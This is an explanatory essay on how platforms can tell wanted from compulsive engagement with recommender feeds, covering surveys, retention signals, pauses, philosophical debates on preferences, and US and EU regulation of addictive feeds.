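A person can watch two baking contests for the same number of hours, one because it suits them and the other because every episode ends on a cliffhanger. A platform can't tell the two apart from records of viewing time, but it can also ask people what they thought, see whether they come back, let them reject what they don't want, or change the feed's design and see what happens.

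### Asking about a whole visit

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after a visit how happy they are with the time they spent. A platform will always get far fewer answers than views, so it would use the answers mainly to find out what kind of content it has. It could then keep ranking by engagement where that looks safe.

They prove a theorem about what the answers should look like in the two-self model, where p is moreishness, q is span, v is the value of an item and W is the value of the outside option. Suppose p equals q. Unwanted items are then as likely as wanted ones to be the reason a visit is long, so each extra item adds half a wanted item on average. The user gains v/2 from it and gives up W. Average net value therefore rises with visit length if v is greater than 2W, and falls if v is less than 2W.

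When p and q differ, one kind of item eventually dominates:

- If q is greater than p, very long visits consist mostly of wanted items, so net value rises with length from some point on. It rises from the start if v is greater than 2W.
- If q is less than p, very long visits consist mostly of unwanted items, so net value falls with length from some point on. It falls from the start if v is less than 2W.

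With v at 3 and W at 1, visits of different lengths would have these average net values:

| Items in the visit | p = 0.8, q = 0.5 | p = 0.5, q = 0.5 | p = 0.5, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 6.5 | 15.3 |

The feed with p at 0.8 and q at 0.5 is the pure-temptation feed from earlier, which gives its users no value on average. Yet satisfaction peaks at two items and then falls, so a platform that saw this pattern could conclude that its content is good but hard to leave.

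Even if users get more out of longer visits, making the feed more tempting can harm them. In the earlier example, when p and q are both 0.5, longer visits are better for the user at every length, but any added temptation lowers net value. Some visits are long because the user had more to gain that day, which makes length itself look beneficial. To find out whether a more engaging feed would help, a platform should give different versions to random groups and compare their answers, instead of comparing long visits with short ones.

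Users also have to take into account the time they spent when they rate a visit. Even with p at 0.8 and q at 0.5, the average number of wanted items rises with the length of the visit, from 1 in the shortest visits to 2.6 in visits of ten items. Users who considered only what they got out of a visit, and not what else they could have done with the time, would rate longer visits higher on any feed.

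Alternatively, the platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. If they wanted two items on average and consumed six, the gap, p/(1 − p), is 4, so p is 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimize this gap, since people who never visit have nothing to regret. When temptation comes with value, a feed that causes some regret can also be better than one that causes none.

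In practice, satisfaction is hard to shift. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from large platforms, universities and a research institute. The platforms that measured satisfaction found that most ranking changes moved it too little to detect reliably. Even Facebook's major switch to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018 increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5%. Effects on broader measures such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is easy for a platform but beyond most outside researchers.

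### Asking about a single video

Ranking systems score individual items rather than whole visits, so platforms mostly survey users about items. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. They train a model on the few answers they get and use it to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

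The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. They also rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered one unfavourable answer and four favourable ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". These surveys can still be useful. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by whether users were likely to call it worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

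In January 2026, Meta described a newer survey model for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Each day, the company asks randomly chosen users to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It previously used rules of thumb to infer interests from behaviour. Of the videos these rules identified as matches, users rated only 48.3% as matches. The new model raised this figure to 63.2%. It also raised the share of true matches found from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy from 59.5% to 71.5%.

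These figures imply that users rated about 39% of all the videos as matches. Picking videos at random would therefore have given a precision of about 39%, so the old rules were only slightly better than chance.

Meta then used the model to adjust its ranking, moving likely matches up and unlikely ones down. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports higher retention.

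This is good evidence that people saw more videos on subjects and in styles they like, but matching someone's interests isn't the same as being valuable to them. Someone trying to give up gambling might truthfully say that a betting video matches their interests closely. A driver with a flat tyre may have no interest in tyres and still badly need a tutorial on changing one. The question also covers only one video at a time, so the answers can't show whether it was worth staying up to watch fifty. And because the model relies heavily on Meta's existing predictions of engagement, it will be poor at distinguishing between videos that people watch and like in the same way but for different reasons.

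### Watching for return visits

Spotify ranks podcasts partly by how many days listeners are likely to come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a related measure they developed at Meta. They asked users straight after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. They asked separate samples two other questions, one about interests and the other, "Was this video worth your time?"

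The researchers then tried to predict who would be back the next day. Using past behaviour and other data, they were right 78% of the time, which rose to 83% when they added the answer about returning. Adding either of the other answers made no significant difference. In a two-week live test, a ranking based partly on the new measure increased visits per user by 0.03% and reduced use of the "not interested" button by 2.6%.

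These results make it harder to treat return visits as a sign of value, because the question closest to value didn't help to predict them. Perhaps one worthwhile video has little influence on whether a person opens the app the next day. But someone who feels unable to stay away could also truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term value to users.

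A more ambitious proposal, from 2024, comes from Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*. They assume that each visit makes another visit more likely for a while, for two reasons. If the content was moreish, the user feels a strong pull that soon fades. If it was valuable, the pull lasts longer. The rate at which the user visits is then

visit rate = base rate + Σ (a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s))

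The sum covers all past visits, and s is the time since each one. The sizes a₁ and a₂ depend on how moreish and how valuable that visit's content was for the user, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates at which the two effects fade. In the simulations, b₁ is usually 4 and b₂ is 1. If time is in days, the effect of moreish content falls to 2% of its original strength after one day, and the effect of valuable content falls to 37%. A platform could estimate the two effects separately by comparing what people saw with how soon they came back and how long they kept returning, and then rank content by value alone.

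Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works with enough data, provided that the two effects fade at different speeds. They tested it only on artificial users who behaved as the model assumes. One test used over a million visits by a single user, which would take about 280 years at ten visits a day. A platform could instead pool data from similar people, as the researchers suggest. But the proof also assumes that what people see on a visit doesn't depend on when they visited before, and this is harder to satisfy because recommender systems constantly adjust to earlier visits.

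Habit is the most serious problem. In the simulations, the estimates of what the user values were very poor when the two effects faded equally fast. Agarwal and colleagues don't model long-term addiction, in which people may return whatever their last visit was like. The payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that habits can last for weeks, and this method would count those habits as value.

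A platform can learn more from return visits if it tracks how many people come back as well as how long they stay. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which users have different outside options and items with higher moreishness are also somewhat more valuable. With moreishness at 0.5, 80% of users visit and consume 3 items on average. At 0.75, those who visit consume 5 items, which would look like a success to a platform that tracked only its visitors, but only 22% of users still come.

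Such losses can take a long time to appear. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including the one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and then exceeded that of a comparison group. A two-week test would have misled both companies about retention.

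### Letting people say no

A "see less often" button gives a clearer signal than a click, but few people press it. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) found a way to learn from the few who do. They studied Twitter notifications and assumed that nobody presses the button on a notification they value. This let them use the button as an anchor for working out how other behaviour relates to value.

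In a simplified, invented example, users value half of the tweets in their notifications and never press the button on those. They press it on 2% of the rest, regardless of what else they do with the tweet. If they press it on 0.1% of the tweets they repost, then they didn't value 5% of their reposted tweets (0.1 divided by 2) and valued the other 95%.

Twitter users often clicked on a notification before rejecting it. An early version of the model did not account for this, so a click lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the tweet from 50% to 32%. Once the researchers accounted for it, the estimate after a click rose to 65%. The estimate was 77% for watching a video, 93% for replying, and 95% for lingering on a tweet for more than 12 seconds.

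The method can miss junk food, as the high figures for replying and lingering show. Epstein and colleagues found that replies carry little information about whether people agree with a post. Someone who can't look away from a quarrel will linger over it and may never think to press a button to see fewer quarrels, in which case the method would count the quarrel as valuable. The method also needs starting assumptions about how much of the content people value. Milli and colleagues assumed that users value none of the notifications sent at random and half of those chosen by the algorithm. They recommend comparing the results with surveys and checking whether more people complain or quit, but in this paper they mainly checked whether the figures looked reasonable.

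Few people use controls of any kind. On most platforms at the workshop, at most a few percent of users adjusted their ranking. But low use is weak evidence that people don't want a control. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default. Some people also report posts to harm an opponent. Even so, Facebook found that when it used rare negative signals to predict what people would dislike, users were 3.3% more likely to call posts worth their time, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

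People also reject content without pressing anything. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 10,000 people and found that many show what the researchers call tolerance: they carry on with something after realising they don't want it, for instance by speeding through a video. When a video platform stopped treating such behaviour as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. That is a useful improvement, but the researchers note that people may also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

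### Pausing the feed

A pause lets the reflective self decide whether to stay, so what people do next should show which self was keeping them there. Suppose span is 0.5 and the platform inserts a pause after the fourth item. If moreishness is 0.8, 88% of the people who would have gone on to a fifth item leave because they no longer want it. If moreishness is 0.2, 25% leave, and if it is zero, nobody does.

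Autoplay should have the opposite effect, because it removes a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if a platform introduces autoplay and people watch much more celebrity gossip but hardly any more science, the gossip is probably more moreish. They also recommend tracking how many people add breaks to their own feeds. If that number grows as the platform makes its content more engaging, the extra engagement is probably unwanted.

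These tests assume that a pause does nothing except return control to the user. Real people may leave because the interruption annoyed them, and a pause in the middle of a good film would drive away viewers who wanted to see the end. In the Netflix experiment described in the previous section, participants who turned autoplay off had sessions about 18 minutes shorter, according to UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*. They also took longer between episodes. The experiment measured how much of their viewing depended on autoplay, but not whether they were glad to watch less.

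The Danish experiment with teenagers is more informative because it also measured satisfaction. A short wait cut the teenagers' TikTok use, but their satisfaction did not fall. A fall in satisfaction would have suggested that the wait was keeping them from something they valued.

### Sleep reminders that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried a gentler interruption, using short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time for bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compares 100,000 users whose ranking favoured these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. with 100,000 whose ranking did not. The platform stopped boosting the clips for each user once one had appeared in their feed. About 18% of the first group received a clip, compared with 2% of the second.

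During the week of the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, the first group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the algorithm learned. A recommender system that underestimates someone's taste for celebrity clips rarely shows them any, so it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. The campaign made the system show some, and when people watched, it revised its estimates and kept recommending related content after the campaign ended. Games, anime and celebrity entertainment took up a larger share of the feed for weeks, and the biggest gains went to the kinds of content most closely associated with celebrity clips beforehand. Live-streams, which the ranking change didn't cover, gained no viewing.

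The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Celebrity entertainment rose from 2.03% of recommended videos to only about 2.06% during the campaign, which seems too little to keep so many people up. People also watched a larger share of what the algorithm recommended, so Luo and colleagues think it became better at choosing videos within each category too. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences are not statistically significant. They also can't rule out that the clips made people fonder of the platform.

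Whatever the cause, the result shows that using interruptions as a test could mislead a platform. If it expected people who had been overstaying to leave, it would have seen users stay longer and might have concluded that its content was valuable, like salad. A blank pause would give the algorithm less to learn from than a celebrity clip about bedtime, which is also another video in the feed. The platform could also keep the test data out of the algorithm's training and follow users for several weeks.

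Luo and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off. Engagement could have risen because the algorithm found videos people valued more, or because it found better ways to keep them awake.

### Combining the signals

A platform can learn more by combining pauses with a survey than by using either alone. For example, it could add pauses to the feeds of a random group, then later ask that group and a control group whether their visits were worth the time.

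| Viewing with pauses | Satisfaction with the visit | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | About the same | People wanted what they were watching |
| Lower | The same or higher | Much of the lost viewing was unwanted |
| Lower | Lower | The pauses interrupted something people valued |

The platform should run the test separately for different kinds of content, because an average across gossip and science could hide a problem with the gossip. If pauses after gossip clips reduce viewing but not satisfaction, while pauses after science clips reduce neither, the platform has reason to give watch time less weight when it ranks gossip.

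This test would miss the rambling tutorial from the two-self model, because its viewers would sit through the pauses and might be satisfied with the video. To find out whether a concise tutorial would have served them better, the platform has to offer each version to a random group and ask whether they solved their problem and how long it took. The test would also miss visits that people never meant to start. The Danish results suggest that a wait before the app opens works better for those visits than a pause inside it.

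A platform can't learn some things from its own users and records. It doesn't see what people do after they close the app, so it can't tell whether they went to bed or opened Reddit. Some participants did open Reddit when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts on other sites. People who have quit no longer answer the platform's surveys. To learn how much of someone's use is habit, researchers have to get that person to stay away for weeks, as the payments in the 2020 experiment did. Students who think they learned a lot from a lecture need a test to show whether they did. And someone who scrolls until three in the morning may rate the visit highly at the time, so the harm would show up only in sleep-tracker data or in how the next day went.

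## Who decides that content people enjoy is bad for them?

Someone who scrolls through videos until three in the morning may enjoy every minute and be exhausted at work the next day. Measuring their lost sleep can't establish that the evening was a mistake, because some evenings are worth a tired morning. Anyone who says the videos were bad for this person has to explain whose judgement they are relying on.

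### Four answers

One answer is that people should decide for themselves, because their choices are the best evidence of what is good for them. People who scroll late into the night know how hard their day was, what else they could have done and how much they mind being tired. Platforms and regulators know almost none of this, and they have their own tastes and interests. Eighteenth-century critics, for example, warned that novels would corrupt the young people who loved them. Defenders of this view can accept that people make mistakes, as long as outsiders deciding for them would make more.

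The economist Robert Sugden defends choice without claiming that people choose well. Collins's review, *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, explains that Sugden wants to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis for economists' advice. Contractarianism asks what arrangements people could each accept for their own reasons, so the standard becomes whether people have the opportunity to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. This conflicts with the models of temptation. In the earlier example of a user who picks from a list, adding gossip to a list with a drama on it cut the user's value from 6 to 2, whereas on Sugden's view it gave the user another option, which the user chose.

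Most of the models give authority to the reflective self instead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user actually wants, so the standard is the user's own considered judgement and no outsider overrules the user. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic example of a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When the addict gives in, it would be odd to say only that he got what he wanted. Some social media users take the same attitude to their own scrolling, since participants in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues were willing to pay for time limits.

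But content can also shape a person's considered judgement of it. A teenager who watches extreme dieting videos every evening might say, on reflection, that they keep her disciplined, but she may have learned to think so from the videos. Some philosophers therefore hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, content that damages her health is bad for her even if she never regrets watching it. This answer covers cases that the others miss, but it requires somebody to decide which things are good for people, as the critics of novels did.

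Harm to others is a separate question. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to coerce an adult. Someone who agrees with Mill can let readers judge their own interests and still want platforms to stop spreading a false rumour about a teacher. This argument doesn't depend on what is good for the reader, so it can't show that a feed is junk food, which depends on what the reader gets out of it.

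### Is there a rational self inside?

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) makes a well-known objection to the case for the reflective self. Behavioural economists often try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes, and treat the result as what those people really want. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain how the shell causes mistakes, but they assume the agent inside is rational without offering a psychological explanation of how it reasons.

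The two-self model fits this description closely. It assumes that the reflective self puts a definite value on each item and knows what an average visit will be worth, but it doesn't explain how that self formed such settled opinions.

Removing people's mistakes may not leave them with a single preference. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Even if we gave this customer perfect information, attention and self-control, we might not know which they "really" prefer, because they may just feel more like eating whatever is in front of them. Similarly, a user may want documentaries on Sunday morning and comedy clips on Friday night, having thought equally carefully both times. A platform that promised to serve users' considered preferences would have to choose which of the two to follow.

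What people say about their habits on reflection can also come from aspiration, a wish to look good, or guilt, as some regret about scrolling does. If someone thinks idleness is shameful but keeps watching comedies, the impulse to watch may serve them better than the belief.

Defenders of the reflective self have replied in two main ways. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what benefits people, not as what makes something a benefit. In their reply to Hausman, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. If preferences are only evidence, a platform can give more weight to a calm judgement than to a tired one because the calm judgement takes more into account, including the effects on the next morning. The platform does not have to claim that the calm judgement comes from a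 truer self.

*The econ within or the econ above* offers another reply by distinguishing two meanings of "rational". Procedural rationality is about reasoning well, which seems to require an inner agent to do the reasoning. Structural rationality requires only that a person's attitudes fit together. A user who wants to be asleep by midnight, wants to run at six and wants to watch one more clip at one in the morning has attitudes that don't fit together, and we can say so without imagining an inner agent. However, consistency alone doesn't tell the user which attitudes to give up, since giving up the early night and the run would also make the user consistent.

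These replies support modest claims better than ambitious ones. When a person sets a time limit and keeps it for twelve weeks, as most did in the 2020 experiment, they have made a stable decision and given something up for it, and we can take that decision seriously without a theory of the self. The objection weakens a precise figure for the net value of a visit more, because such a figure is valid only if the reflective self would give the same answer whenever it was asked.

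### Wanting reliable news

News is a good test of stated preferences because nearly everyone knows which answer sounds respectable. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, giving more to the kinds they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged significantly more with such sources while scrolling.

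This tells us little about how common the conflict is. Kim and colleagues wanted to know how people explain it, so they left out four people who didn't show it. It was also easy to count as conflicted, since participants only had to engage with a low-quality post and give that kind of post one coin or none. Someone who spread ten coins as evenly as possible over eight posts would give six of them one coin each, so even a person with hardly any preference could seem conflicted.

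The researchers then interviewed the participants. To reduce social-desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, Kim and colleagues asked them to design a feed for an invented person, or persona, instead of asking about their own feeds. A person who reads gossip every night may tell an interviewer that they want more science, but participants had less reason to disguise their habits when they didn't have to defend them. They could choose a 24-year-old liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a 21-year-old conservative. They said what should guide that person's feed, then ranked posts from a set of 15 and removed any they thought unsuitable.

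Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy as a guiding principle, and only five mentioned entertainment. The feeds they made resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, so asking people what a feed should show did not produce an echo chamber here.

But people designing a feed for someone else may choose differently than they would for themselves, as a host who loves chips may still serve guests salad. Kim and colleagues accept that the personas may have distanced participants' answers from how they think about their own feeds. Participants also allocated coins on their own behalf, and these allocations matched the feeds they later designed better than they matched the engagement ranking, which partly answers the concern. The allocations could also reflect a wish to look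 good, though, even if nobody asked about reliability directly.

The task also mixes different standards. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Kim and colleagues cite, distinguishes between what people would want if rational and informed, what is best for them, and what is morally right. A participant who puts a fact-check at the top of a young conservative's feed could have any of these in mind. The results are therefore better evidence of what people think a feed should show than of what they would be glad to have read.

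Four participants ended up with feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they couldn't recognise the posts they wanted and picked ones that grabbed attention.

### Do people like the feed they ask for?

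If stated preferences are mostly aspirational, people should be disappointed when they get what they asked for. Researchers can now test this because language models can sort posts by almost any description.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rank their own X feeds by 19 basic principles, such as caring, tradition and wealth. Psychologists call these principles "values", in a different sense from the benefit a user gets from content. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each principle, and the user gave each principle a weight between −1 and 1. The system multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and reputation −0.5, a post about volunteers that scores 5 for caring and 0 for reputation gets 5 points. A celebrity's charity selfie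 that scores 4 for caring and 6 for reputation gets 4 − 3 = 1, so it ranks lower.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own feed side by side and were asked which one expressed more of a principle they held strongly. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings. They were right 63.4% of the time overall, and 72.6% when they had moved only one slider. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, the overall rate implies that they recognised it only about 27% of the time.

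These experiments tested whether people recognised the feed, not whether they liked it. A user could recognise a feed full of caring posts and still find it dull. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also report that the feeds people designed ordered posts almost independently of X's ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. They conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the principles users want to see. That goes too far, because shuffling the posts at random would also produce a correlation of about zero. The low correlation shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but not that they improved it.

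In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to describe in writing a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post to avoid. The other half wrote a second description using written instructions that covered similar points. Everyone then compared two feeds of Bluesky posts, one based on their first description and the other on their answers or second description.

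| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People also liked 56% of the posts in the interview-built feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds built from their first descriptions. Many had left something important out of those descriptions. One participant asked for news about "my community" and, when the interviewer asked where that was, said northeast Ohio. The resulting feed had more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

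The interview did not always help. Some people found the resulting feed repetitive, and a Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after adding other requirements. People who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings to the posts from their first description than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that thinking about what they wanted made people more demanding. If so, the interview partly created the preferences it was meant to uncover, as Infante and colleagues would expect.

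The 48% figure is good evidence that help lets people ask for what they want more effectively. It doesn't show whether they would prefer such a feed to a platform's own, because both feeds tested followed the user's instructions and neither used engagement. People also judged each feed after reading its top 20 posts once, and an aspirational feed might do well in that test but go unread by the following week. The audit of Twitter described earlier comes closest to a direct comparison. Ranking by stated preference produced a less angry feed there, but participants didn't use that feed over time either.

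### Feature, age or kind of content

American states have mostly avoided telling adults what is good for them. California's law on "addictive feeds", SB 976, restricts platforms according to both feature and user age. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, platforms need a parent's consent before showing a minor a feed based on the minor's past behaviour. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day and requires companies to assess by 2027 whether users are minors. Judge Edward Davila has refused more than once to block the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

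Meta, Google and TikTok had argued that choosing posts for a teenager is a form of free speech. In his ruling of 5 August 2026, Davila answered that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of users' "own perceived interests", so it carries no message from the company. This reasoning is close to the view that engagement shows what people want, and it makes the law harder to justify on other grounds, because somebody has to explain why teenagers shouldn't have a feed that only reflects their interests. One explanation, suggested by the two-self model, is that the feed mainly reflects what the impulsive self responds to.

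The companies' challenge is now before a federal appeals court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also objects to the law in *California's “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026). It argues that the law violates teenagers' own rights by keeping them from using recommendations to find what other people have to say. In effect, the group applies the case for choice to people under 18.

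Other states rely more on age. In October, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's use of social media, as Law360 reported in *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. The judges said the law was as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). In June, another appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors. Masnick and Gellis write critically about such cases on the blog *Techdirt*, where the post on Ohio accuses the court of relying on horror stories and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated.

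An age limit lets parents or the state decide, but it has little to do with what is in the feed. It blocks science videos as well as gossip for a 15-year-old and allows a 30-year-old to see both, even though the adults in the 2020 experiment also used social media more than they wanted to.

An Arkansas law would judge algorithms and design features by their outcomes. According to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026), it would prohibit those that could "cause" users' suicide, eating disorders, drug purchases or addiction to social media. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, is challenging the law. A rule about outcomes fits the claim that harm depends on content, since it would leave harmless feeds alone. But a company can't know in advance which viewers a video will harm. To be safe, it might remove videos about recovering from an eating disorder as well as videos that encourage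 one.

New York leaves more of the decision to users. It passed a law requiring platforms to display warnings, and NetChoice sued the state in November. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, presents the group's argument that the state can't make websites deliver its messages.

The European Union has gone furthest towards judging kinds of content, under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission began with features, finding in February 2026 that TikTok's infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. TikTok called the finding "categorically false". In November, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* added a complaint about repeated videos on subjects such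 as sadness, isolation and body image, and mentioned vulnerable adults as well as minors.

In its November finding, the Commission rejects the idea that watching shows what people want. It objects that TikTok's system treats continued watching of weight-loss videos as "positive signs of interest", a phrase quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). According to Loupia's *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (2026), TikTok may keep recommending such videos after a user presses "Not interested". The Commission can object to this without a theory of what is good for people, because the user has told TikTok to stop, but it needs such a theory for users who never press the button and would say they like the videos.

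The Commission also takes into account that the same video can help one person and hurt another. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the harm may come from repetition, even if TikTok's rules allow every video. One dieting clip may be useful but fifty in a row may not be, while fifty baking clips are probably fine. TikTok says it already breaks up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes, but Isola points out that it doesn't state in its risk report how much repetition it tolerates. To show that its measures work, TikTok counts the videos it removes for breaking its rules, but that count can't show whether someone is still getting a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

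All these EU findings are preliminary. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), November's preliminary finding is the fifth against the company, and none has yet had far-reaching consequences.

If harm depends on content, the Commission's November finding fits the evidence better than rules based on features or age. American legislators have a legal reason to avoid regulating by content, because courts are most suspicious of laws that single out speech on that basis. Rules based on features can still work where the feature itself causes the problem, as autoplay does when it removes the decision to continue. They work less well for personalisation, which also helps people find films and podcasts that suit them.

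For adults, regulators could instead require platforms to offer controls. Isola expects that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may give people an effective way to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll. Those who trust people's choices and those who trust the reflective self can both support this, since users would decide for themselves, but they are more likely to disagree about the default. Far more people kept Meta's like counts hidden when that was the default than chose to hide them. A right to switch off autoplay would therefore probably change little for most adults, but requiring it to be off by default could change a great deal.
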